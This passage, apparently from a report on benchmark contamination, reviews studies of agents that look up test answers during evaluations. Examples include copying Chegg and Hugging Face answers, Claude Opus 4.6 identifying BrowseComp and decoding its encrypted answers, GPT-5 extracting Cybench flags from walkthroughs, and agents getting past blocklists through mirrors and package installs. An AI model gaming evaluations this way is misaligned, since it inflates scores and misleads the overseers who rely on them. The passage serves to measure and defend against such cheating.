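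*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* describes one such run by Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available research agent. While working on a medical exam question, the agent opened a page on the homework site Chegg that contained the answer. It then dropped its own reasoning and adopted that answer. Online copies of a question sometimes list the answer options in a different order, which can mislead the agent at first, but it often corrects itself a step or two later.

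An agent may submit a published answer even after working out its own. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research agent had already calculated an answer. It then found a copy of the test online, compared its answer with the one in the copy, and submitted the copy's answer.

### A private split of a public benchmark

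A solver with web access may be able to find hidden test items online if they come from a public benchmark. Suppose the 100 hidden airline items come from such a benchmark, and the solver may search the web for travel rules. The proposer adds an instruction to search for the customer's exact wording before answering. The instruction looks like sensible research advice and contains no test content. If the searches turn up answers to 10 of the 30 items that the solver used to fail, the number it passes rises from 70 to 80 and the gate accepts the edit. New customers' requests have not been published, so the success rate on new tasks stays at 70 percent.

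Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. They suspect that several of the search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. If so, an edit that gave an agent a better search tool could also open a leak, even if the prompt stayed the same.

A proposer with web access can reach the hidden items more directly. It can read the development items, and one of them may be enough to identify the benchmark. The public release also contains the hidden items, so the proposer can write rules for all of them without knowing which ones the gate uses. The ForgeCode case may have involved a similar transfer, if the agent downloaded its solutions as the Terminal-Bench team reported. The cases below all involve solvers, so they do not show how often proposers search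 for test items. Cutting off the proposer's web access would probably hinder it little, since it can usually work from development traces.

### Copies on Hugging Face

Han and colleagues, who work at the evaluation company Scale AI, tested three Perplexity agents on three benchmarks in mid-2025. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions, and SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual ones. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and each agent attempted each of these four times. The team logged every source the agents retrieved and flagged an attempt if any source's URL contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

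The check flagged about 3.4 percent of HLE questions for each agent, around 1 percent of SimpleQA questions, and between 1.9 and 4.2 percent of GPQA questions. In some flagged runs, the agent wrote that it had found the dataset and its answer.

The check can produce both false positives and false negatives. For HLE, it searched addresses for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete", and even a page with a matching address may not have displayed the question at hand. It also missed every copy outside Hugging Face. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, the results suggested that pages published later on other websites had also helped the agents.

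The most widely repeated figure from this study is a 15 percent drop in accuracy on the flagged questions after the team blocked Hugging Face. CAISI's *Background*, part of its review of cheating in evaluations, describes it as a fall in the models' performance, which sounds like a fall in the whole benchmark score. For Sonar Pro on HLE, only 84 of the 2,500 questions were flagged. If the agent lost 15 percentage points on those, it lost about 13 questions, or half a percentage point of the total score. That is small, but enough to matter when two leading models are nearly tied or when a gate accepts any gain above zero.

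Most of these copies should not have been public. The owners of HLE and GPQA had restricted access to their datasets on Hugging Face, but users with access had reuploaded the data without the restriction. Some had also removed the *canary string*, a unique text marker that benchmark authors put in their files so that others can find or filter out copies. The team asked for several HLE copies to be taken down or restricted, but users can still upload new ones.

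### Three levels of exposure

A Hugging Face URL shows that the agent reached a site where the test may be posted, but not what it read there. The 2026 study of deep research agents therefore uses a different detector for each of its three levels of exposure.

At the lowest level, *benchmark metadata leakage*, a link reveals the test. The detector compares each link with a list of patterns, which includes sites that often carry test material (such as GitHub, Hugging Face and the flashcard site Quizlet), dataset names, and ordinary words such as "test" and "question". A link to an article about liver function tests could therefore count as a leak, so a match is only weak evidence of one. The researchers note that the detector can also miss leaks, because its list omits many sites that carry test questions.

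*Question-context leakage* means that a visited page contains the question's wording or its specific background, such as the article from which someone wrote the question, but not the answer. The detector finds the longest unbroken run of text that the page shares with the question and divides it by the question's length:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common substring}}{\text{length of the question}}$$

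If a page repeats 360 consecutive characters of a 400-character question, the overlap is 0.9. But if the copy differs by one word in the middle, the longest shared run is about half the question and the overlap falls below 0.5, although any reader would recognise the question. If the question's writer paraphrased an article, the overlap with that article may be close to zero.

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges each page for *explicit answer leakage*, because string comparison cannot reliably show whether an answer on the page belongs to the question. The model reports a leak only if the page repeats long stretches of the question word for word and explicitly pairs them with the correct answer. A similar question about a patient of a different age does not count, nor does a medical guideline from which the agent could deduce the answer.

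The researchers compared the judge's decisions with human decisions. *Precision* is the share of reported leaks that are real, and *recall* is the share of real leaks that the judge reports. On Medbullets, a set of practice questions for doctors, precision was 100 percent and recall was 83.3 percent. On MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, precision was 94.85 percent, but the researchers could not calculate recall because they checked only the reported leaks.

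The recall figure depends on very few cases. People labelled the first 160 Medbullets questions, and the judge reported only ten leaks in the whole dataset. Since its precision was perfect, a recall of 83.3 percent must mean that it found 5 of 6 leaks or 10 of 12. The figure also leaves out translated or reworded copies with the right answer, because the strict definition does not count them as leaks.

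A developer could run the same detectors on a gate's traces. But the judge needs the hidden questions and answers, so it must run where neither the solver nor the proposer can read its input. The proposer should not see the judge's written explanations either.

### How often the answer was on the page

The main experiment ran Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks. The last two columns count questions for which the agent retrieved at least one suspicious link, and questions for which it opened a page with the answer:

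| Benchmark | Released | Questions | Suspicious link | Answer on a visited page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2022 | 2,089 | 1,556 (74%) | 507 (24.3%) |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 2021 | 544 | 162 (30%) | 42 (7.7%) |
| Medbullets | 2025 | 298 | 95 (32%) | 9 (3.0%) |
| MedQA | 2020 | 1,273 | 401 (32%) | 34 (2.7%) |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 2025 | 149 | 72 (48%) | 3 (2.0%) |
| MedXpertQA | 2025 | 2,450 | 994 (41%) | 23 (0.9%) |

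The most serious result was for MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams. The agent opened a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. The researchers had removed the shorter half of the questions in both MedMCQA and MMLU because short questions tend to test simple recall. The figure therefore covers only the longer half of MedMCQA, and longer questions may be easier to match to a web page.

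*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* attributes the higher rates to age, since older benchmarks have had more time to spread. Age can't be the whole explanation, because MedQA is the oldest of the six but has a lower rate than Medbullets. The amount of searching probably matters too. The agent had more chances to find a copy on MedMCQA, where it took about 16 steps per question, than on MedQA, where it took fewer than 7.

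The table also shows that a suspicious link is weak evidence of a leak. On MedXpertQA, 994 questions produced such a link, but only 23 of them led to a page with the answer. A page containing the question's text was a better warning sign. In four of the five benchmarks with enough data, agents that had seen such a page went on to find the answer at 2.5 to 6.7 times the usual rate. Some of this increase may arise because popular questions appear on many sites, both with and without their answers.

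Rates also vary widely between agents. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and the answer for 60, and another commercial agent, Step Deep Research, did so for 9. Tongyi's rate on the full benchmark was under 3 percent. People confirmed the commercial agents' cases by hand, but this difference in method is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A developer therefore cannot apply one agent's leak rate on a benchmark to a different agent.

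Valyu Deep Research, which searches curated sources such as the medical library PubMed, had no leaks on those 100 questions. The researchers then gave it 100 questions from PubMedQA, a test written from PubMed articles. The appendix lists 65 leaks on these questions, but the main text gives a rate of 78 percent. By either figure, restricting search to a curated collection offers little protection when the test comes from that collection.

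### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

BrowseComp's questions require web search, so an evaluator cannot turn off the search tool. Its designers encoded the published answers to keep them out of ordinary search results.

The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists 11 answers that an improved detection program flagged as unintended solutions. They came from a multi-agent run, in which several copies of the model worked on each of the 1,266 problems. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that in two of the 11, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decoded the published answers. The other nine were presumably ordinary leaks, in which the model found an answer on an open page.

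The two unusual runs began with a legitimate search. In one, the model processed about 30 million tokens in twelve languages, and hundreds of searches failed. The question was so oddly specific that the model suspected it was being tested. It went through known benchmarks, ruled one out after checking 122 of its questions, and identified BrowseComp. After decoding the answers, it confirmed one with a normal web search and submitted the other directly. Anthropic knows of no earlier case in which a model identified and solved an evaluation without being told which one it was.

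The model tried the same approach on 16 more problems and failed, for example because a site required a login. In four cases, the model searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable reply, so looking for the test can also lower a score.

The Decoder gives rates of 0.87 percent for the multi-agent run and 0.24 percent for a single agent. These are 11 and 3 of the 1,266 problems, so they include all the flagged cases, not only those in which the model identified the test. The difference matters for improvement loops because adding agents is an ordinary configuration change. But the single-agent count includes only cases that an earlier check had missed, so the real difference may be smaller.

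These rates are low, and two successful runs are weak evidence of how often other models would do the same. But they show that encoding protects published answers mainly from accidental discovery. A capable agent with code tools and a large budget may get past it.

### Write-ups and merged fixes

For hacking challenges and software bugs, the answer may be online even if nobody has copied the benchmark. People publish walkthroughs of old hacking competitions, and open-source projects publish their bug fixes.

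Cybench, for example, consists of 40 challenges from past competitions. The solver must find a *flag*, a secret string that proves success. CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved three challenges, and the older OpenAI model o3 had solved one, using walkthroughs or flags from the web. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the competition's flag format and submitted the match. None of the other models in CAISI's logs succeeded this way.

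Stein and colleagues later audited 464 successful Cybench runs and judged that 16, or 3.4 percent, involved cheating, across 13 tasks and four models. Their definition of cheating includes other tricks, such as overwriting tests, so at most 16 runs relied on public write-ups. CAISI's lower bound of 0.3 percent for Cybench is not directly comparable, because it is a share of all logged runs, including failures.

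Other models also look up solutions. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute listed searching online for solutions among the common forms of cheating in its cyber evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute attributes such behaviour largely to how developers train a model, not only to how capable it is.

The highest rates come from a 2026 study by Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent. Jain reports the study in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. It used SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real bugs that the developers of public projects have since fixed. A model audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without access to the pass or fail results. It classified 63 percent of the successful runs as cases where the agent had retrieved the fix rather than working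 it out.

In 57 percent of all runs, the agent found the accepted change or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9 percent, it took the fix from the project's git history, stored in the test environment. SWE-bench had already removed future commits from its own environments, but Cursor was using older copies.

Jain also describes how an agent can suspect that a fix exists. One task, from a related benchmark, concerned a 2019 bug in the program jq. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the machine's installed copy of jq, which was newer than the fix. The agent concluded that someone had solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

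Cursor has an interest in this study's results because it has a competing model, Composer 2.5, and recommends its own private benchmark as an alternative. But the results do not favor Composer, which lost more points on SWE-bench Pro than any other model in the study when Cursor blocked access to the web and the git history. Cursor blocked both together, so the drop in scores cannot be attributed to web search alone. An agent that copied a fix might also have been able to write one, so the 63 percent does not measure how much scores were inflated.

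CAISI had found far fewer lookups on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where o3 solved 2 of 498 tasks by reading newer code and the other models solved none that way. The models, tasks and auditing methods all differ, so the two results do not establish a trend by themselves. In Cursor's runs, the model also tried to retrieve a fix more often when prompted to keep working without stopping. A proposer could easily add such an instruction after reading traces in which the solver gave up too early.

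### Blocking sites and pages

The usual response is a *blocklist* of sites or pages that the solver may not open. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes one for software tasks that blocks five GitHub domains when each container starts. The git history is also absent until the tests run. The center warns that stronger models may find ways around these measures.

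A blocklist covers only the sites its author has thought of. One agent in Cursor's study found a mirror of SWE-bench that contained the hidden tests and the reference fix, and a block on GitHub would not have stopped it. Agents can also get fixes from package registries. In CAISI's logs, o3 sometimes used the standard Python installer to fetch the newest version of the library it was supposed to repair, then read the corrected source code. Cursor's stricter set-up allows network access only to an approved list of package registries, so an agent could still do this unless the software also restricts which versions it can install.

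A block inside the solver's container has no effect on search tools that run on the model provider's servers. These tools need a filter in the search service itself, such as the one Perplexity offers.

Filtering pages by their content is more thorough. Software outside the solver's reach can compare every retrieved page with the hidden items and withhold any page that shares a long passage with one of them. This catches copies on unknown sites but misses reworded ones. It also catches few bug fixes, because a page with the corrected code may contain none of the task's text. Han and colleagues recommend combining several layers of filters with checks of the agents' logs, since each layer misses something.

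Copies of a benchmark cannot be older than the benchmark, so limiting a search to earlier pages should exclude them. However, Perplexity's date filter relies on information that some pages lack, so it can let newer pages through. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on forecasting questions, where any page from after the event can reveal the outcome. Retrieved pages directly revealed the answer for 41 percent of the questions on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo. Even a perfect date filter would admit older sources, such as the exam site that a benchmark's questions came from.

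An *allowlist* blocks everything except named sites. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains how the centre chose its limits. Its agents mostly used the internet to install software, and on hacking challenges they also consulted documentation and a database of factored numbers. CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline, and in cyber evaluations it permits package installation and a few approved sites. It also added rules to its prompts, because it had never told the agents not to look up Cybench solutions. Such rules remove an ambiguity, but someone still has to check whether the agents follow them.

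### Snapshots and private items

Some tasks need broad search, which an allowlist would make impossible. These tasks can use an *offline snapshot*, a fixed collection of saved pages with its own search tool. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* recommends a shared snapshot, so that agents differ only in their models and reasoning.

A snapshot has further advantages for an improvement loop. The developer can search the whole collection for hidden items once and remove the matches before the first round. The gate tests both configurations on the same pages, whereas on the live web a new copy of an item could appear between the two runs. The solver's queries also stay on the developer's machines, so they cannot create the public query pages that Anthropic observed.

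Searching a snapshot is less realistic than searching the live web. A snapshot goes out of date and may lack the page that an honest solver needs. An edit that teaches the solver to search better may show no benefit if the better pages are missing. Like Valyu's collection, a snapshot may also contain the test's source documents.

Writing new test items and never publishing them leaves no copies for a web search to find. Jain prefers this approach for coding, with tasks from private repositories, because the solver can then use the web as it would in real work. But a live search sends part of each item to an outside company, and publishing the agents' logs can expose the rest. An improvement loop repeats the same items in every round, so they need protection from both leaks throughout the loop, not just in a final test.

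Another option is to replace the items regularly. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes LiveBrowseComp, which uses only facts from the previous 90 days and has experts check each question. Models without web access answer fewer than 2 percent of the questions correctly. Using recent facts mainly prevents models from answering from memory, but recent questions have also had less time to spread online. The advantage fades as the questions age, and a developer who replaces them during a search can no longer compare new scores directly with old ones.

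### When search is part of the ability

One could reasonably object that a good research agent should find existing answers. Programmers look for published fixes to known bugs, and an employer would want an agent to do the same. Anthropic did not treat the BrowseComp runs as a security problem because nobody had told the model to avoid such sources.

According to CAISI, a measurement fails if the agent solves the task in a way that the evaluator did not intend, even if the agent broke no rule. CAISI counts a lookup as contamination when the information would not be available in the real situation that the test imitates. SWE-bench imitates fixing a bug that nobody has fixed yet, so reading a later fix is contamination.

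The same lookup can be legitimate in a different test. Suppose a company wants an agent to maintain software that depends on many public libraries, and half of the bugs its users report already have published fixes. Finding those fixes is then a large part of the job, so an offline test would underestimate a good agent. But if nearly all the test bugs have published fixes, the score will still be too high, because the agent can solve a larger share of them by searching than it could of the company's bugs.

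Han and colleagues object to using HLE, SimpleQA and GPQA for search agents because these benchmarks were not designed to measure search. They recommend benchmarks that were, such as BrowseComp. This makes the score easier to interpret but does not prevent leaks, as the runs by Claude Opus 4.6 show. An agent that finds BrowseComp's answer file has searched well, but the file does not help it answer questions that aren't in a benchmark.

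For the airline agent, the developer can decide which lookups to allow by their source. A new customer's fee appears in the fare table on the airline's website, so the solver should be able to look it up there during the test too. A copy of item 17 with its answer doesn't help with any other customer's booking. An allowlist containing only the airline's site would let the solver look up the fee but prevent it from retrieving the copied item.

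## Test items already in the training data

A model trained on public copies of test items may recall them in every run, even offline and in an empty directory. This contamination happens before the improvement loop starts, and the loop's developer usually can't inspect the training data.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes this from a milder problem, in which the training data includes a benchmark's training examples but not its test items. A model that has seen 10,000 school maths problems may solve the next one by habit, while a model that has seen only three may have to reason through it. Such practice can also raise scores, but it gives the model no information about particular hidden items.

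### Recall by the solver and the proposer

If a test item was in the training data, the solver may recall the answer when it reads the task, and the proposer may write hints from memory, even though the loop never shows the proposer a hidden item.

The proposer may need only one development item to recognise the benchmark. In an example from *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o read one statement from a personality questionnaire and named the questionnaire and the trait the statement measures. Sometimes an identifier is enough. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a coding task and its solution from the task's public identifier. A bare "fail" listed beside the benchmark's own identifier could therefore reveal a whole item.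 Replacing these identifiers with random ones removes that clue.

Hints from memory can also be wrong. An optimiser wrote the answer key that Lumer and colleagues found. The optimiser had traces and feedback to work from, but several entries in the key still did not match the reference answers.

An edit can also help the solver recall test items from its training data. It might tell the solver to state its first guess before analysing the task, or present the task in the same layout as the published benchmark. Neither edit contains test content, so a search for copied text would find nothing.

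### Twenty familiar items

Suppose the airline agent's model saw 20 of the 100 hidden items in training. The solver passes 12 of these 20 and 58 of the other 80, for a total of 70. An edit that prompts recall then raises accuracy on the familiar items from 60 to 90 percent and changes nothing else. The gain is

$$20 \times (0.90 - 0.60) = 6 \text{ items}.$$

The hidden score rises to 76, and the gate accepts the edit. New customers get no better service, so all 6 points are inflation.

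Repeating the evaluation does not help, because the solver recalls the same answers each time, which only makes the gain look more reliable. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar items before the edit would not have revealed the problem either. The solver passed 60 percent of the familiar items and 72.5 percent of the unfamiliar ones, so its training appeared to give it no advantage.

### Evidence that recall can lie dormant

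Nobody seems to have tested directly whether automatic prompt optimisers select edits that prompt recall. The closest evidence comes from experiments on maths problems.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, studied Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, whose scores on the benchmark MATH-500 improved even when they were trained with random rewards. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each problem's text. The model reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6 percent of the problems and gave the right answer for 53.6 percent. The corresponding figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a newer benchmark, Qwen reproduced none of the missing text and answered only 2 percent of the problems correctly, so general skill at guessing does not explain its MATH-500 results.

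Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on them, but random rewards brought no reliable gain. They conclude that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 because this training method tends to strengthen outputs that a model was already likely to produce, including memorised answers.

Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 when the prompt used the official chat template, the standard layout for conversations. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model already achieved without the template. Removing the template with a configuration edit would have raised the score just as well. But the template also affected results on the new arithmetic problems, so recall may explain only part of the template's effect.

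In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the model by copying internal signals, layer by layer, from a Qwen model trained with random or wrong rewards into the original model. They traced the retrieval of memorised answers mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could raise or lower performance on the contaminated benchmarks by strengthening or weakening particular neurons there. They treated any question that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, which assumes part of the conclusion, but their comparisons with Llama and with a newer benchmark make the explanation more credible. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that this explanation accounts for the gains on particular benchmarks but leaves open why further training can help one version of a model use a skill more readily than another.

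A prompt can also suppress recall. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested models on the courtroom video game *Ace Attorney*, whose script is available online. At first, models that could reproduce the script more closely scored higher. This correlation disappeared after the researchers changed the prompt to discourage recall, and scores then correlated with the quality of the models' reasoning, as judged by another model. A different prompt could probably increase recall.

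*The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark of questions about tables, relies on a similar idea. It presents each question in 35 prompt formats, on the assumption that memorised answers depend on exact wording. A model that succeeds in only one format gets 2.8 percent for that question. This would limit the benefit of an edit that happens to find one format that works, but the paper does not test the assumption about memorised answers.

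### Memories that return after clean training

A contaminated model can look clean at one stage of development and contaminated at the next. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) inserted five copies of two test sets, one for maths and one for coding, near the start of a 25-billion-token training run. Scores on those tests jumped, then fell almost to the level of a model trained without the copies.

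They then trained both versions further on material that contained no test items. The gap returned and was between 2 and 4 percentage points in most cases. After *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, the contaminated version did better only on the leaked tests. After *reinforcement learning*, which rewards correct answers, it also did somewhat better on related tests that had not leaked. Some of what it learned from the test items was therefore useful elsewhere, so not all of the gap should count as inflation. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the error bars leave out variation between training runs, so gaps of this size are uncertain.

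*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that even a single copy of a test set in the training data can help a model. It also finds that training on fresh data dilutes the effect and, unlike Kocyigit and Yildirim, that fine-tuning can overwrite memorised problems. Its models were even smaller, with at most 344 million parameters. Neither study shows how long a frontier model remembers a test item.

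### Searching the training text

The methods for detecting training contamination need different kinds of access:

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| N-gram overlap | The training text |
| Canary string | The training text, or a model that will complete text |
| Completing partial items | The model's text output |
| Item-order test | The probability the model assigns to a given text |
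| Membership inference | Usually the probabilities of individual tokens |
| New equivalent items | The model's text output, and someone to write the items |

An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive words. A company that trains models can search its data for n-grams that also occur in a test item, then remove the matching documents. Some matches are false alarms. The reading test SQuAD, for example, uses Wikipedia passages, so a match may mean only that the data included Wikipedia. The search also misses reworded and translated copies. Earlier work cited by Kocyigit and Yildirim found that these can raise scores too.

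Outsiders rarely have a model's training text, so *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searches the public web for the wording of the test questions. A match shows that a copy was available online, but not that the model trained on it.

A canary string makes the company's search easier because it identifies every intact copy of the benchmark. An outsider can give a model the first half of the string and check whether it produces the rest. If it does, the model was almost certainly trained on a document containing the string, though that document might have been an article about canary strings. If it doesn't, the result proves little. The string is also no help when someone has removed it from a copy, as happened with some of the Hugging Face copies. The original source of a test item never had the string, so strict filtering would remove a marked copy of a coding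 benchmark but leave the projects its bugs came from.

### Asking the model to complete an item

Wu and colleagues used a test that needs only the model's text output and can reveal which items the model has memorized. The tester shows the model the start of an item and compares its continuation with the original. In related tests, the tester hides one part of an item, such as an answer option, and asks the model to fill it in.

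Some problem endings are easy to guess. When Wu and colleagues showed models the first 80 percent of each problem, even Llama completed 17.8 percent of MATH-500 exactly. A high completion rate is therefore convincing evidence that a model has seen the test only if the rate is lower on new items, or lower for another model that probably hasn't seen the test.

A low completion rate does not prove that a model never saw the test items. Given 80 percent of each question's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 2.9 percent of MinervaMath questions, about the same as Llama's 2.2 percent. Yet Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated because Qwen's score on it rose sharply after training with meaningless rewards. Qwen may have memorized answers without the exact wording of the questions, or the rise may have had another cause.

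### The item-order test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a test with a known false-alarm rate. A published benchmark lists its items in a particular order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file has no reason to find it more likely than any other order. The test works as follows:

1. Divide the file into blocks of consecutive items.
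2. Compute the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items within the block many times, and average the same quantity over the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract the average from the published order's value, and check statistically whether the difference tends to be positive across blocks.

To try out the test, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data that contained ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that occurred at least ten times, but none of the three that occurred once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

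A hidden set of 100 items would be hard to check this way. The smallest set that the test detected in the first experiment had 544 items and appeared 100 times in the training data. A developer could test the whole public benchmark instead, but the result would not show which items the model has memorized. The test also misses copies with the items in a different order, and many commercial services don't return the probabilities it requires. The guarantee against false alarms fails if the published order is not arbitrary, for instance because the file groups similar questions.

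The early results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from models far behind today's. Oren and colleagues tested models such as Llama 2 and GPT-2 and found little sign of widespread contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to instruction-tuned models with 7 billion parameters and flagged several multilingual benchmarks. The test cannot rule out that the training data contained a few copies of a benchmark.

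### Membership inference after reinforcement learning

*Membership inference* tries to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data. Ordinary training makes a model assign higher probabilities to text it has seen, and the usual methods rely on this. One measures how predictable the text is to the model overall. Another examines only the least predictable tokens, since memorised text should contain few tokens to which the model assigns a low probability.

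Reinforcement learning weakens this signal because it rewards successful answers instead of training the model to reproduce a text. Tao, Wang and colleagues (*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, 2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on data that included some items from two maths contests and two collections of logic puzzles. They then tested methods for detecting which items the models had seen. They scored each method by its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen seen item above a randomly chosen unseen one. The most common probability-based methods averaged between 0.42 and 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5.

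The paper's own method, Self-Critique, has the model solve a problem and then solve it in a different way. At each token, it records how uncertain the model is about what comes next. If the pattern of uncertainty hardly changes between the two solutions, the model may be stuck on a solution path that training rewarded. Average AUC was 0.70 for one model and 0.64 for the other. The method needs only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, which some commercial services provide.

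This is an improvement, but it is too weak to sort hidden items reliably. Suppose a detector with an AUC of 0.70 flags the 20 most suspicious of the airline agent's 100 items. If the scores of seen and unseen items follow bell curves of equal width, it will find about 8 of the 20 seen items and wrongly flag 12 unseen ones. The 0.70 is also uncertain, because each maths contest has only 30 problems.

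Later training can also hide earlier contamination. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on solutions to half the questions in six benchmarks. It scored 8.8 points higher on average than a model fine-tuned without those solutions. A short period of reinforcement learning on clean data then weakened all ten detection methods they tried, but the contaminated model kept a lead of about 5 points. Detection weakened because the reinforcement learning had made the model's probabilities for seen and unseen items more alike, not because the model had forgotten the items.

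Wang and colleagues also tried adding test questions only during reinforcement learning and found no significant score inflation in short runs. The contamination that Tao and colleagues try to detect may therefore inflate scores less than contamination during fine-tuning, though longer runs could have a larger effect.

### Writing new equivalent items

A developer can write new items that test the same skill and compare scores on the old and new sets, instead of looking for traces of the old items. GSM1k is a new set of this kind for GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. The method needs no access to probabilities or training data, and it also reveals the effects of reworded copies and heavy practice on similar problems.

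The comparison is fair only if the new items are as difficult as the old ones. Harder items lower the score in a way that looks like contamination, while easier ones can hide it. People can attempt both sets to check this, as in the LiveBrowseComp study below. A program can also create many variants of each item by changing names and numbers, but a model that remembers how to solve the original will still have an advantage. The new items then have to stay private, or the next generation of models will be trained on them too.

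### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public Python projects. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on it because models had seen some of the problems in training and because many of the tests were faulty.

The first sign of contamination was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The model could have learned that from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark.

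For every task, OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the task description, the tests and the official fix, and had 15 turns to draw out details. Because its questions could have given the answer away, a second model checked the strongest cases for hints, and people then reviewed those cases. All three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

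Gemini's is the most convincing of the published examples because the prompt contained only the task's identifier, yet the model supplied both the faulty and the corrected pattern for checking usernames. GPT-5.2 was given part of the task description, which revealed much of the fix, but it also added a password condition that the description did not mention. Claude quoted lines that the fix had removed, but those lines were in the public project before the fix, so quoting them does not show that the model had seen the solution.

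OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks are contaminated or how much the scores rose as a result.

The finding about faulty tests comes from a different analysis, of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had often failed. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4 percent of them. That figure does not measure contamination, and it does not apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose the tasks for their high failure rate.

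But the two problems can reinforce each other. If a test requires a function name that the description never mentions, a good programmer will probably fail, while a model that remembers the original fix will pass. In an improvement loop, an edit that prompts recall would therefore raise scores most on the tasks with the worst tests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Using its questioning method, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of recall on that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But it later estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so the benchmark is not a sound test despite being less contaminated.

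### LiveBrowseComp and prior knowledge

A model can also use general knowledge to answer a test question that wasn't in its training data. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) examines whether search agents find answers on the web or mainly use it to confirm answers they could already give.

The researchers first tested the agents without search tools. One model still answered 44.5 percent of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts. This doesn't prove contamination, as the study points out, because a model with broad knowledge may recognise the person or event a question describes.

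They then restored search but removed every document that supported the correct answer. Across six models, the average success rate fell to 6.2 percent, compared with 26.1 percent without search. In the search records they analysed, more than half of the queries were based on ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved page. They conclude that agents often guess first and then search for confirmation. But the drop may have another cause. Some of the remaining documents were similar to the right ones but misleading, so even an agent that used evidence sensibly might have changed a correct guess.

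To make prior knowledge less useful, the team wrote 335 new questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days. They drew these facts from six regularly updated sources, including databases of films, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and left out widely reported events. Reviewers checked that each question had one answer and that older pages could not supply it. They dropped any question that one of three test solvers answered within 30 minutes.

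The eleven models could answer almost none of these questions without search. With search, their average scores ranged from 28.0 to 43.2 percent, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 percent on BrowseComp. The abstract gives a drop of 25 to 40 points, but two models' scores fell by less, DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 23.1 points and DeepSeek v3.2's by 13.8. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the eleven and came sixth on the new questions.

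People solved 30 percent of a sample of BrowseComp questions and 31 percent of the new ones, in similar times. This is good evidence that the new questions are not simply harder. But memory may not explain the entire drop, because the agents' search tool may be worse than the tools people used at finding recent and obscure pages.

Adding an instruction to guess the answer and then look for support would probably raise an agent's score on BrowseComp, but it would help much less with questions about last month's events. A gate that used only BrowseComp items would not distinguish this edit from one that improved the agent's searching.

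### When contamination cancels out

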